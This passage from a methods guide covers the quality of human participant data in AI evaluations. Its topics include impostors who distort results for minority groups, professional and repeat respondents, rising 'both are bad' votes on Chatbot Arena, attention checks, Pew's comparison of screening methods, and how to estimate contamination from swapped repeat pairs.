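Location checks on Prolific have found little. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used about 1,800 participants in each of the US and the UK. Only four of them were using a detectable virtual private network, which can disguise a location. Eight US participants and 55 UK participants appeared to be abroad. Nearly all of those 55 appeared to be in the United States, though the issues they raised in their answers looked British. These counts are minimums, because the checks would miss a well-disguised connection.

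Participants lie about more than their country. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* that a team led by the neuroscientist Isabel Gauthier tried to recruit twins online and found that most of the pairs were not twins. Gauthier could not tell whether the participants had lied to the platform when they joined or to the researchers later.

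### How impostors create differences between groups

False claims of group membership do the most harm in small groups, because a few impostors can outnumber the real members. Suppose a study has 9,500 genuine participants and 500 bogus ones. If 2% of the genuine participants belong to a minority and half of the bogus ones claim to, the study will record 190 real members and 250 impostors.

| | Minority | Everyone else |
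|---|---|---|
| Genuine participants | 190 | 9,310 |
| Bogus participants | 250 | 250 |
| Share bogus | 57% | 3% |
| Call a reply offensive (true rate 10% in both) | 61% | 12% |
| Prefer model A (true rate 60% in both) | 54% | 60% |

The fourth row assumes that bogus participants always answer "yes", and the last row assumes that they answer at random. The two groups hold identical views, but in the study the minority appears to take offence five times as often. A developer might retrain a chatbot to respect a sensitivity that comes only from bogus answers.

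According to Mercer, bogus participants disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and in Pew's 2023 comparison the average errors for those groups were nearly twice the error for the whole population. Researchers seek out these groups, so claiming to belong to one gets people into more studies. Question wording may also contribute, because surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes/no question and bogus participants tend to answer "yes".

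Quotas can increase false claims about identity. Once the places for the majority are full, people can join only by claiming to belong to a group that still has room. Attention checks can't catch impostors who answer carefully. For example, someone in another country who poses as a member of an American minority may read every reply and vote sincerely, and the minority will then appear to hold that other country's values.

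A researcher who plans to compare groups should therefore ask about membership without revealing which answer qualifies, offer a list instead of a yes/no question, and compare the answer with what the participant told the platform earlier. A match is weak evidence if the person lied from the start, as the false twins may have done. For a very small group, it may be better to recruit through an organisation that knows its members. Because Prolific verifies identity, the age differences in Petrova and colleagues' leaderboard are less suspect than they would be on an exchange, but a comparison between age groups is still the kind that impostors distort.

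### Matching the source to the purpose

A workable rule is to define the population the conclusion will be about, then use the cheapest source that can show its participants belong to that population. Jost observes that researchers often pick a panel for convenience and justify the choice afterwards.

If a study estimates a figure for the general public, such as the share of Americans who would trust a chatbot's medical advice, only a random-sample panel provides a sound basis for a margin of error. Vetting removes bad participants but doesn't make the rest typical of the public. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* raises this concern for research on AI, comparing Prolific samples with larger panels balanced to match the census.

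To find out which of two models people prefer, a vetted platform with demographic quotas is usually good enough. Jost considers convenience samples less of a problem in experiments, as long as whatever makes the sample unusual is unrelated to the effect being studied. In a preference study the two may well be related, since people who test chatbots for money could value different things in a reply. Researchers could check how much this matters by giving a few of the same comparisons to a random-sample panel. Zhang and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. They bought samples of 15,000 people from the polling company YouGov to describe preferences in five countries, and used paid annotators for the long conversations. They call the annotator subsets "balanced" rather than "representative".

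Website visitors suit an ongoing ranking, as long as the researcher makes claims only about people who use the site. Exchanges are a last resort for populations too rare to recruit through a vetted platform. MTurk is defensible only with a pool of workers the researcher has already tested.

Expert judgments are necessary when an answer can contain errors that most people won't notice. Crowdworkers can judge whether a legal explanation is clear, but their votes are poor evidence that it states the law correctly. If researchers recruit experts through an employer or professional body, that organization can vouch for their credentials. On a general platform, researchers should give participants a short test of their expertise before the main task. Experts are the wrong participants for a study of what the public likes, because their tastes may differ from other people's.

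A capability baseline has to be measured on the people the claim is about, working under the conditions it states. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 "fact checkers" from a pool that Prolific had already qualified for AI work, and dropped four who failed attention checks. Participants could search the internet and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The resulting score is for experienced people using tools, and it would be misleading to present it as the score of an average person working unaided.

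When it matters that participants work unaided, supervising them may help more than recruiting from a better panel. Jost cites research in which students in a laboratory matched or outperformed professional panels, whereas the undergraduates in Douglas and colleagues' comparison did worse than Prolific's participants. For baselines that have to be collected online, Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly for a preliminary study and inviting only the high-quality participants to the main one. The preliminary study should select for attention and honesty. If it selects for skill at the task, the baseline will rise, and the published comparison will be between the AI system and people who are better at the task than average.

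## What experienced and professional participants do to results

A researcher who keeps inviting back the most reliable participants ends up with a pool of experienced ones. Survey methodologists call such people professional respondents, a term that can mean they take a great many studies, depend on the income, have seen the same materials before, or have learned what researchers reward. These traits don't always occur together, since someone might take ten studies a day for fun without needing the money. Each can bias a preference study in a different way.

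### How each kind of experience could bias a vote

People who take many studies can contribute a large share of the responses. In the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, the most active 1% of participants cast 22% of the votes. If these people chose model A 40% of the time and everyone else chose it 60% of the time, A's win rate would be 55.6% with every vote weighted equally, but 59.8% with every person weighted equally.

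People who have compared hundreds of pairs of answers may also take shortcuts, such as glancing at the length and formatting and then voting. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), where people compared outputs of deliberately different quality, length could account for about 66% of their above-chance preference for the better output. Longer answers are often better, so this doesn't establish that anyone judged by length alone.

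Participants who depend on the income can become either hurried or careful. People who are paid per task earn more by working faster, but they lose money when a client rejects their work. In a preference study no vote is wrong, so a client has little basis for rejecting one, and participants can hurry with little risk of losing pay.

Participants who have seen an item before can repeat their old vote from memory. Those who have compared the same models many times may also recognise a model by its style, which defeats the purpose of hiding its name.

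Participants learn what researchers reward from how researchers check participants' answers. If a company paid a bonus for agreeing with the majority, annotators would start choosing the answer they expected others to choose, probably the longer, tidier one. Agreement would rise, making the data look more reliable, but the votes would show less about what each person prefers.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and try to help them find it. Blind comparisons limit this, because someone who wants to please can't easily tell which answer came from the favoured model. In *Participant Non-Naïveté and Effect Sizes*, Fung, Hauser and Jacobson (2026) told people the true purpose of experiments on judgment and decision-making, and the effects did not consistently get larger. But telling people the purpose has enlarged effects in studies of feelings, so a rating of how much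 someone enjoyed a conversation may be more vulnerable than a choice between two answers.

### Do frequent participants give worse data?

The survey evidence is mixed, partly because researchers disagree about who counts as a professional. *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels* (Hillygus, Jackson and Young, 2014) reports that some put the threshold at four surveys a month and others at 30. Several of the earlier studies it reviews found that frequent survey-takers finish faster, and one found that they more often pick the first option. But a study of 17 panels found that people who belonged to several panels and took more surveys were less likely to misbehave.

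Hillygus and colleagues examined 1,000 Americans who took a long political survey through YouGov in 2010. The frequent survey-takers were no faster than the others and no more likely to give the same answer all the way down a grid, but they skipped more questions, answered "don't know" more often and typed more junk into text boxes. Most of these differences lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for each person's political knowledge, so many of the "don't know" answers may have been honest.

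The frequent survey-takers also made the sample more like the public:

| | One panel | Three or more panels | Outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew which party controlled the House | 91% | 74% | 38% |
| Reported voting in 2010 | 89% | 74% | 45.5% |

The benchmarks are a telephone poll of a random sample and a government survey. Hillygus and colleagues suspect that occasional participants joined because they liked politics, while frequent ones joined for the money. Excluding the frequent ones would have left a sample even more interested in politics. Something similar could happen in a chatbot study if AI enthusiasts are the most likely to volunteer, because participants who will take any paid study may be closer to ordinary users.

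People may understate how many surveys they take, so *Survey Professionalism* (Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues, 2024) used browsing histories from 2018 and 2019 that participants agreed to share. It defined professionals as people who visited survey sites more than 100 times a day, including visits to find surveys and collect rewards.

| Source of participants | Participants | Professionals | Professionals' median speed advantage | All participants who tried to take a questionnaire twice |
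|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisements | 707 | 1.7% | 13.4% | 26.7% |
| YouGov | 957 | 7.6% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Lucid, an exchange | 2,222 | 34.7% | 6.9% | 71.5% |

The professionals were faster, but their answers were as stable as everyone else's when the researchers repeated questions in a later survey. Random clicking would have made their answers less stable. Professionals were also far more likely to return to a questionnaire at least an hour after their first visit. The researchers could see these return visits but not whether the person completed the questionnaire again. People who share their browsing history for a reward may also be unusually keen on paid surveys, so the table could overstate how common professionals are.

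Speed is weak evidence of carelessness. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked people's mouse movements as they compared two AI responses. Annotators agreed less when reading times were longer, perhaps because difficult comparisons take longer. Agreement was higher when annotators reread a response, which they did in about half of the trials.

This evidence doesn't justify excluding people just because they take many surveys. Concern about people entering the same study more than once is better supported, especially on exchanges, where one person can arrive through two panels.

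### Meeting the same study twice

Prior exposure to a task can shrink the effects an experiment measures, even when participants are honest and attentive. *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015) had people complete the same 12 tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially when the researchers had moved people to a different experimental condition.

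A study might show the same medical advice to two groups, telling one that a doctor wrote it and the other that an AI did. A participant who returns and sees the other label will probably realise what the study is about, and may give both versions the same rating to be consistent. The study would then underestimate the effect of the label.

But repetition doesn't weaken every effect. MTurk workers repeated nine experiments on perception, memory and language after three or four days, and the effects were just as large the second time, even with identical materials. Every participant saw all the conditions, and the purpose was hard to guess. A blind comparison of two chatbots has much the same structure, so earlier participation probably does less damage there than in the experiment with the doctor and AI labels.

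Participants in human baselines may already know the answers. *Upon Repeated Reflection* examines this problem for a test that includes a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The paper notes that solutions are easy to find online and cites a finding that 60% of MTurk workers used forums.

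Practice alone helps some people. In an experiment the article describes, 62 participants worked through 110 problems, including 50 versions of the puzzle. On the puzzle, 38 participants were wrong throughout, 14 were right throughout, and 10 seemed to improve. If all 10 were answering correctly by the end, the share of participants getting it right rose from 23% to 39%. A baseline taken at the end would then have been much higher than one taken at the start.

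### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Experience with AI can also change the judgments of people who have never taken part in a study. The Arena study by Chen and colleagues offers evidence of this, since people increasingly rejected both answers while their comparisons between answers stayed stable. The study used 1,260,967 blind votes from Arena's public log. The unchanged models were either dated versions that their developers had fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or models whose files are public. Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models only with itself at other dates, so changes in the mix of models on the site could not create a trend.

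For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and its average was 17.1%. These votes replaced votes for one of the two models, while the share of ties barely changed. Over seven months of 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points, but the estimated change in the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that chose one of the two models) was zero, give or take 1.9 points.

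One explanation is that people reject both answers when even the better one falls below their personal minimum. They don't need a minimum to choose between two answers, so a higher minimum can produce more rejections without changing which model they prefer. Growing carelessness fits these results less well, because it should have pushed the stronger model's share towards 50%. That share did fall during the first months of the data, which begin in May 2023, but people cast few votes then, and those votes covered a small set of early models.

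Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged models | 1.71 points |
| Easy English prompts with a single message | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Most active 1% of participants removed | 1.65 |
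| Same participant over time | 1.90 |
| Same participant and same pair of models | 2.30 |
| Each participant's first recorded vote | 1.25 per month of arrival |

The trend persisted on easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages, which suggests that it didn't come from harder prompts making the same models look worse. It also appeared for models whose answers stayed about the same length, so it is less likely that companies caused it by altering the hidden instructions or length limits of supposedly fixed models. Redesigns of the voting page didn't explain it either. However, the log doesn't contain the text of prompts or answers, so a subtle change in what people asked could still account for part of the rise.

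Individual participants became harsher over time. The 1.90-point estimate comes from 24,508 participants whose votes spanned at least a month. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. By August 2024, a participant's first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote in May 2023. Time on Arena therefore can't fully explain the change, and newcomers may have formed their expectations by using better chatbots elsewhere. Within the same calendar month, though, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from less experienced participants.

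These comparisons use network addresses to identify participants, so colleagues who share an office connection may be counted as one person, and someone who votes over both home and mobile connections may be counted as two. Some apparent newcomers could therefore be regulars on a new connection, and some apparent changes within a participant could be differences between people who share an address. The evidence that verdicts changed is less affected than the evidence about who changed, because the main estimate doesn't use addresses to follow people.

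The cause is also uncertain. The average strength of Arena's models rose almost steadily over those months, so the study can't separate the effect of better models from the effects of other changes during that time. People may have raised their standards or become better at noticing faults.

### Frozen reference models

A researcher can measure this drift by having participants judge the same unchanged models in every period. Suppose that between January and June, the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 12% to 21% for a company's chatbot and from 16% to 24% for the unchanged models. Drift would account for eight of the chatbot's nine percentage points, so only one point might reflect a change in the chatbot.

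Chen and colleagues tested this remedy on 18 frozen models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and the number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three.

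A frozen model still receives new prompts, so a set of saved prompts and answers is a stricter reference. Researchers should show these to different people each time, or prior exposure will affect the results. They will also need to add newer references over time, because once participants reject a model nearly every time, researchers can't use it to detect any further rise in standards.

The uncorrected figure is also worth reporting. If users really expect more than they did a year ago, an unchanged chatbot satisfies them less, and its developer needs to know that.

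### What trained annotators gain and lose

AI developers often want experienced participants because complicated tasks take time to learn. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. The average time per text fell from 6.56 minutes to 5.86.

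The psychologists and communication experts also listed more possible consequences per text, with the average rising from 2.28 to 3.27, while the average for teenagers, parents and teachers rose only from 2.45 to 2.51. Practice seems to have most helped people who already had relevant knowledge, although everyone had seen the repeated texts before, and familiarity may explain some of the gain. Agreement between annotators hardly changed.

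Practice can make annotators faster without clearly improving quality. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, and they gave the same label more times in a row, which could be a sign of habit. Speed was not associated with quality, as measured by agreement.

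Training also makes annotators less like ordinary users. Someone who has spent weeks applying a company's guidelines may penalise an answer for ignoring a formatting instruction that most users would not notice. This helps when checking whether a chatbot follows instructions, but makes it harder to predict which chatbot the public will like.

A developer who wants to use a trained pool to estimate public preferences can first give the same comparisons to a fresh sample of ordinary users. About 400 votes per group would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference in win rates near 50 or 60%, and about 1,500 per group would detect a five-point difference. Both numbers need to be larger if each person votes many times.

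### Limiting and recording experience

A cap on tasks per person prevents a few people from deciding the result. In a study of 10,000 votes, a cap of 50 requires at least 200 participants and limits each to 0.5% of the total. The cap also limits how many answers any one person can produce with an LLM. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* allowed each participant one hour to answer up to 17 questions. If a study runs in batches, the cap should apply across all of them.

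Recruitment filters that exclude beginners can work against a cap on experienced workers. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) found that 5.7% of MTurk workers completed 42.2% of the tasks in their records. Researchers commonly required at least 100 completed tasks, which excluded nearly 35% of workers. Robinson and colleagues report that inexperienced workers gave good data, and suggest limiting the number of highly experienced workers or recruiting set numbers at each level of experience. Given MTurk's later decline, this advice now makes more sense on a platform that vets its participants.

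Researchers should record how many studies each person has taken in the past month, how many of those involved judging AI, and how much the person relies on the income. These numbers are more useful than a label such as "professional", since there is no agreed threshold for it. Counts from the platform are better than participants' own estimates. Participants' memory of prior exposure is also unreliable. *Brain power* (Boyes, 2016) quotes a warning from Chandler and colleagues that self-reports miss some repeat participants, including some whose behaviour had changed substantially.

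Researchers can prevent repeat exposure by keeping participants' platform IDs and blocking those people from later versions of the study. *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) found that workers often took part in several related experiments and explained how to use MTurk's screening features to prevent this. If researchers can't block repeat participants, the next best option is to use new prompts. A human baseline should use questions whose answers aren't online.

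Repeating a few comparisons can reveal whether annotators' preferences are drifting, but some votes will change even without drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and favoured the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Drift is more plausible if the changes mostly go in one direction, such as towards longer answers.

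Studies should report win rates separately for experienced and inexperienced participants, because if the two rates differ, the overall rate depends on how many of each the researchers recruited. A difference doesn't prove that practice changed anyone's judgment, since frequent participants may also differ from others in age, income or interest in AI. To test the effect of practice, researchers could randomly assign some newcomers to judge several hundred pairs and others to judge none, then give both groups the same new comparisons.

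## Checking whether participants pay attention

An experienced participant with an honest profile may still vote without reading. To detect this, researchers include attention checks, which are items with a known right answer, and search the data for signs such as implausibly fast replies. Every method misses some careless participants and flags some careful ones.

### Attention as a matter of degree

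*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced a check that survey researchers still use. It looks like an ordinary question about which sports the participant enjoys, but the instructions above it tell participants to ignore the list and click on the title.

At New York University, 213 participants took the check after two short experiments, and 46% failed it. In one experiment, participants imagined a hot day on the beach and named the most they would pay for a can of soda. Some read that it came from a "fancy resort", others that it came from a "run-down grocery store". Only those few words differed, so anyone who skimmed the story could miss them.

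| | Would pay at the resort | Would pay at the grocery store |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | $3.04 | $2.05 |
| Failed the check | $2.43 | $3.05 |

Across the whole sample, the source of the soda made no significant difference to the price people named, but it did among those who passed the attention check. The contrast between those who passed and those who failed is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. The difference between the two groups' effects was not itself statistically significant, partly because the prices named by those who failed had about seven times the variance. Asking people how hard they had tried would not have identified those who failed, since both groups rated their own motivation almost equally.

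Oppenheimer and his co-authors tested whether people who fail the check just don't care where a soda comes from. They put the check at the start of a second study, with 144 participants, and made everyone repeat it until they passed. Fifty people failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second try. These 50 then offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else, so they could do the task properly once the check made them read. Supervision also helped, as 28.7% of one group of students failed a paper version of the check, compared with 14.0% of a similar group who were supervised.

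*Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2015) recommends attention-check questions, called screeners, for online surveys. The underlying study treats attention as a continuum, with some people reading nothing and others reading only some of the text. A single pass-or-fail question splits that continuum at one arbitrary point, so using several makes sense. *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* (Berinsky et al.) found that two grid questions and two multiple-choice questions work well.

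Attention also varies within a single survey. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, looked for contradictions in a large American election survey run by YouGov, which had already removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions or typed nonsense. Depending on the year, 4–6% of the remaining participants still contradicted themselves, for example by supporting both a right to abortion as a matter of choice and a ban in all circumstances, or both more police and fewer police. Only about 2% contradicted themselves on both issues, so most of those who contradicted themselves did so just once.

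### What the common checks catch and miss

*Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys* (Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct measures of attention, such as check questions, from indirect ones, such as response times. The simplest direct measure is an instructed-response item, such as "Please select 'strongly disagree'". Kung et al. (2018) report that these items have been very successful at screening out careless participants.

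Items that tell participants which answer to choose are easy to add to AI evaluations. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), each batch of 30 social media posts contained three such items, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, collected a human baseline for a test of business decisions and mixed in dummy scenarios that told participants which of three actions to pick. They discarded every answer from anyone who failed. A single scenario of this kind would still miss about a third of participants who click at random.

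Passing an instructed-response item shows only that the participant read the instruction. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled German TikTok comments about immigrants. One participant passed the checks, but their average agreement with the others on which comments were negative was 0.13, only slightly above chance. The researchers excluded this participant as well.

The check with the sports list is stricter, because the key instruction is inside a long paragraph. It catches people who skim as well as people who click at random. It can also catch careful people who have answered many questions about hobbies and assume they know how this one works. Participants who have seen the check before may recognise it at a glance and pass without reading anything else.

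Contradictory statements are harder to recognise as checks, and they produce usable data from everyone who answers sensibly. But they miss many careless participants. Someone who answers "support" or "oppose" at random will support both halves of a pair 25% of the time, so one pair catches 25% of such people and two pairs catch about 44%. If careless participants instead give the same answer throughout a page, one pair catches half of them (those who always choose "support") and two pairs catch up to 75%. So if 5% of a sample contradict themselves on one pair, the share not paying attention to it could be between 10% and 20%.

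A minimum response time can help identify inattentive participants without extra questions. Two 300-word replies take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a vote after ten seconds can't reflect a full reading of both. But a participant may not need to read both in full if one opens with an obvious mistake. A minimum time also doesn't catch people who open the page and watch television before voting. It works best when set low enough that only someone who read almost nothing would vote sooner.

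Repeated answers are a sign of carelessness only when a careful participant would be unlikely to give them. If a study randomizes which side each model appears on, a careful participant has a 1 in 512 chance of choosing the same side in all ten votes. Among 5,000 careful participants, about ten would do so by chance. With ratings, repeated answers can be correct. If ten replies are all harmless, a careful participant rates all ten "harmless". In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system, removing everyone who chose the same label for all ten items left the core findings unchanged.

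Open-ended questions reveal aimless clicking because they require a written answer. A careless participant may type random letters or something that would suit a product review, such as "Good service". However, attentive participants may also write short answers because they have little to say. Written answers also take time to read, and a good one no longer shows that a person was paying attention, because an LLM can write a relevant paragraph in seconds.

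Traditional checks catch few of the people who answer only for the reward. Blatte and Schaffner cite a Pew Research Center study in which 84% of bogus respondents passed such checks.

### Pew's test of three screening methods

Pew tried stronger methods on an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults, run from 14 to 19 November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. Mercer compared the full sample with the respondents left after each of three kinds of screening, weighting every version to match the same census figures.

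Participants answered trap questions about experiences that almost nobody has had. They said whether they used Fizzypress, a social media site that Pew invented, and whether they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Later, they said whether they had visited the International Space Station and whether they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, only two of which were ever built. Between 6% and 10% said "yes" to each question, and 18% said "yes" to at least one. A few may have confused the closed agency with the Railroad Retirement Board, which does pay benefits, but no similar confusion explains the 10% who said they had visited the space station.

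Prescreening tests people before the survey begins. Pew used Sentry, a CloudResearch product that asks a few questions designed to provoke careless answers, checks whether a written reply is relevant or pasted in, and inspects the participant's device, location and browser. Sentry normally turns away people who fail, but Pew let them in to see how they would answer. Of the sample, 48% had failed at least one test.

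Voter-file matching keeps only participants whose name and address appear in a commercial database of registered voters. It removed 64% of the sample.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a bad open-ended answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
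| Average first-option effect | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The first-option effect is how much more often people choose an answer when it comes first in the list. For example, 43% of the unscreened sample said that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first, but only 34% did when it came second. The order should have almost no effect on people who read both options.

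Trap questions did about as well as prescreening while removing about 3,400 fewer people, which suggests that prescreening turned away many participants who were answering properly. The comparison is not quite even, because trap questions remove people for saying "yes", which almost guaranteed a fall in yes-saying, and prescreening tests a written answer, which may be why it did best on written answers. The first-option effect is a fairer measure because neither method selects on it directly, and the two methods performed nearly equally on it. Neither removed the effect completely, and some of what remains probably comes from genuine participants who settle for the first acceptable option.

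Voter-file matching made the data worse because careful people were less willing to identify themselves. About half the sample declined to give a name and address. Only 3% of those who declined said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Searching the database then did little to help. Of those who gave their details, 73% matched a record, and 12% of the people matched had still said "yes" to ten or more questions. Mercer suggests that some bogus respondents gave someone else's real details. An AI developer who requires participants' full names to prove good faith could make the same mistake.

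The bogus answers were also skewed toward one candidate. Pew randomized the order of the candidates, so random clicking or always choosing the first name would have split the votes evenly. Yet participants who said "yes" to ten or more questions claimed to have voted for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by a margin of 30 points, and those who gave bad written answers did so by 29. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, participants who habitually said "yes" favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer attributes this to many of them simply naming the winner. In the formula for contaminated win rates, *b* would be about 0.65 in the 2024 survey instead of 0.5.

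This lean towards the winner happened to bring the unscreened result closer to the actual one. Trump won by about two points, and the full sample showed a tie. Every screening method moved the estimate towards Harris and further from the actual result, because the genuine participants favoured Harris more than voters did and the bogus answers had hidden this bias. A headline figure that matches a known result is therefore poor evidence of clean data. Careless participants could lean towards a famous chatbot in the same way if a study shows the models' names.

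### Comparisons with a known answer

A preference judgment has no right answer, so to check attention, researchers usually include a pair with an obvious winner. Zhang and colleagues used sets of four replies in which only one was relevant to the prompt. When the prompt requested an essay for a high school science project, for instance, one reply was an essay and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke.

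These tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more. Annotators worked in groups of 500 who shared a country and language, and a group could start the main work only once it had passed at least 85% of its tests. Auditors also read the annotators' written reasons for their choices in more than 1,000 conversations, and at least 85% of a group's reasons had to get a medium or high quality rating. In the main phase, annotators explained 28% of their choices. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted them in or seemed to have used AI to write them.

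Altogether they removed more than 350 annotators, about one for every ten in the published data. The written explanations probably led to many of these removals. Training consisted of ten tasks, so if the tests were spread evenly, an annotator would have seen only about one test and had little chance to fail twice. Showing a recipe in place of an essay also catches only people who read nothing, because someone who reads the first line of each reply and picks the tidiest relevant one will always pass.

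A harder attention check would use two relevant, well-formatted replies, one of which contains a clear mistake further down, such as a chicken dish in a week of vegetarian dinners. Researchers should first try such pairs on people they trust to read carefully. If those people disagree about which reply is better, the pair shouldn't be used as a check.

Identical pairs show the same reply twice. A participant who can vote for a tie should do so, and one who repeatedly picks a winner is probably not reading. This check will not catch someone who clicks "tie" on everything, and it may fail a conscientious participant who assumes the replies must differ and looks for a difference. If the study doesn't allow ties, identical pairs have no right answer, but they still show whether participants as a group favour one side of the screen.

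### Estimating contamination from swapped repeats

A researcher can also show participants a pair they have already judged, with the two replies on opposite sides. Careful participants will usually choose the same reply again, although they will sometimes change their minds when the two are close. Random clickers will choose a different reply half the time. The study's overall reversal rate is a mixture of the two, so it can be used to estimate the contamination rate. If *r* is the reversal rate among careful participants and *R* is the rate in the whole study, then:

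$$R = (1-c)\,r + 0.5\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{R - r}{0.5 - r}$$

Suppose careful participants reverse 10% of their choices and participants overall reverse 18%. Then *c* is 0.08 divided by 0.40, or 0.20, meaning a fifth of the choices are random. With 1,000 repeated pairs, sampling error alone gives *c* a range of about 14% to 26%.

The estimate depends heavily on *r*. If careful participants reverse only 5% of their choices, the same 18% implies that 29% of choices are random. If they reverse 15%, it implies 9%. A researcher should therefore measure *r* by having a small, supervised group judge the same pairs twice, with the same gap between showings as in the main study. Using a value of *r* from another study is risky. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed 32% of their choices, and nothing suggests that they were careless.

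Even without knowing *r*, a researcher can estimate the maximum share of random choices. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and LLM judges in several languages, repeated 10% of its pairs with the order of the replies swapped, and the human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. If careful participants never changed their minds, a reversal rate below 10% would mean that fewer than 20% of choices were random. Careful participants sometimes change their minds, so the true share was probably much lower.

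A participant who always clicks on the left reverses every time, because the two replies swap sides between showings. A few such people can therefore produce as many reversals as a larger number of random clickers. In the example, the reversal rate would also be 18% if about 9% of participants always clicked left. The researcher can tell the two cases apart by counting how often people chose each side. The table assumes 1,000 repeated pairs and careful participants with no favourite side.

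| Who is careless | Total reversals | Chose left both times | Chose right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% click at random | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 9% always click left | 180 | 134 | 46 |

*Language Model Council* (2024) sorts LLM judges' repeated verdicts in this way, as consistent, biased towards the first position or biased towards the second, and the method works just as well for people.

Swapped repeats can't detect a participant who always picks the longer reply, since that person will be perfectly consistent. They are also better for judging a study than for judging an individual. If each participant sees five repeats, a careful participant with a 10% reversal rate has a 41% chance of at least one reversal, so excluding people for a single reversal would remove a large part of the sample.

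### What a failed check says about one person

A failed check is stronger evidence of inattention when inattention is more common. If 100 of 1,000 participants are inattentive, a check that catches 70% of inattentive participants and wrongly flags 5% of careful ones will flag 70 inattentive participants and 45 careful ones. Only 61% of those flagged are inattentive. If the researcher removes everyone flagged, 885 participants remain, of whom 30 (3.4%) are inattentive.

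| Inattentive at the start | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged who are inattentive | Inattentive among those who remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 49 | 22% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 70 | 45 | 61% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 210 | 35 | 86% | 11.9% |

Most participants who fail an attention check on a well-vetted platform may have been paying attention, whereas most who fail on a survey exchange probably weren't. But many other inattentive participants on the exchange will have passed.

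Excluding people only after two failures protects careful participants. If failures on two such checks were independent, only about two of the 900 careful participants in the example would be excluded, but 51 of the 100 inattentive ones would remain. In practice, failures are rarely independent. For example, a confusing layout can make the same careful person fail twice.

Requiring a perfect score can exclude good participants. *CounterCount* (2026), which asked people to count features in images, tested candidates on images with known answers and accepted those who got at least seven out of eight right (87.5%). A cutoff of eight out of eight would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of otherwise excellent annotators. Even someone who is right 97% of the time has a 22% chance of making at least one mistake in eight questions.

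### Careless participants or badly designed tasks

A high failure rate on attention checks may be due more to the task than to the participants. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) recruited 124 people through Prolific to find errors in short hotel advertisements written by an LLM. Each participant compared eight advertisements and two attention checks with the hotels' full descriptions, and marked any words that the descriptions didn't support. One check advertised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of participants passed, while two LLMs, Gemma3 and o3-mini, both did.

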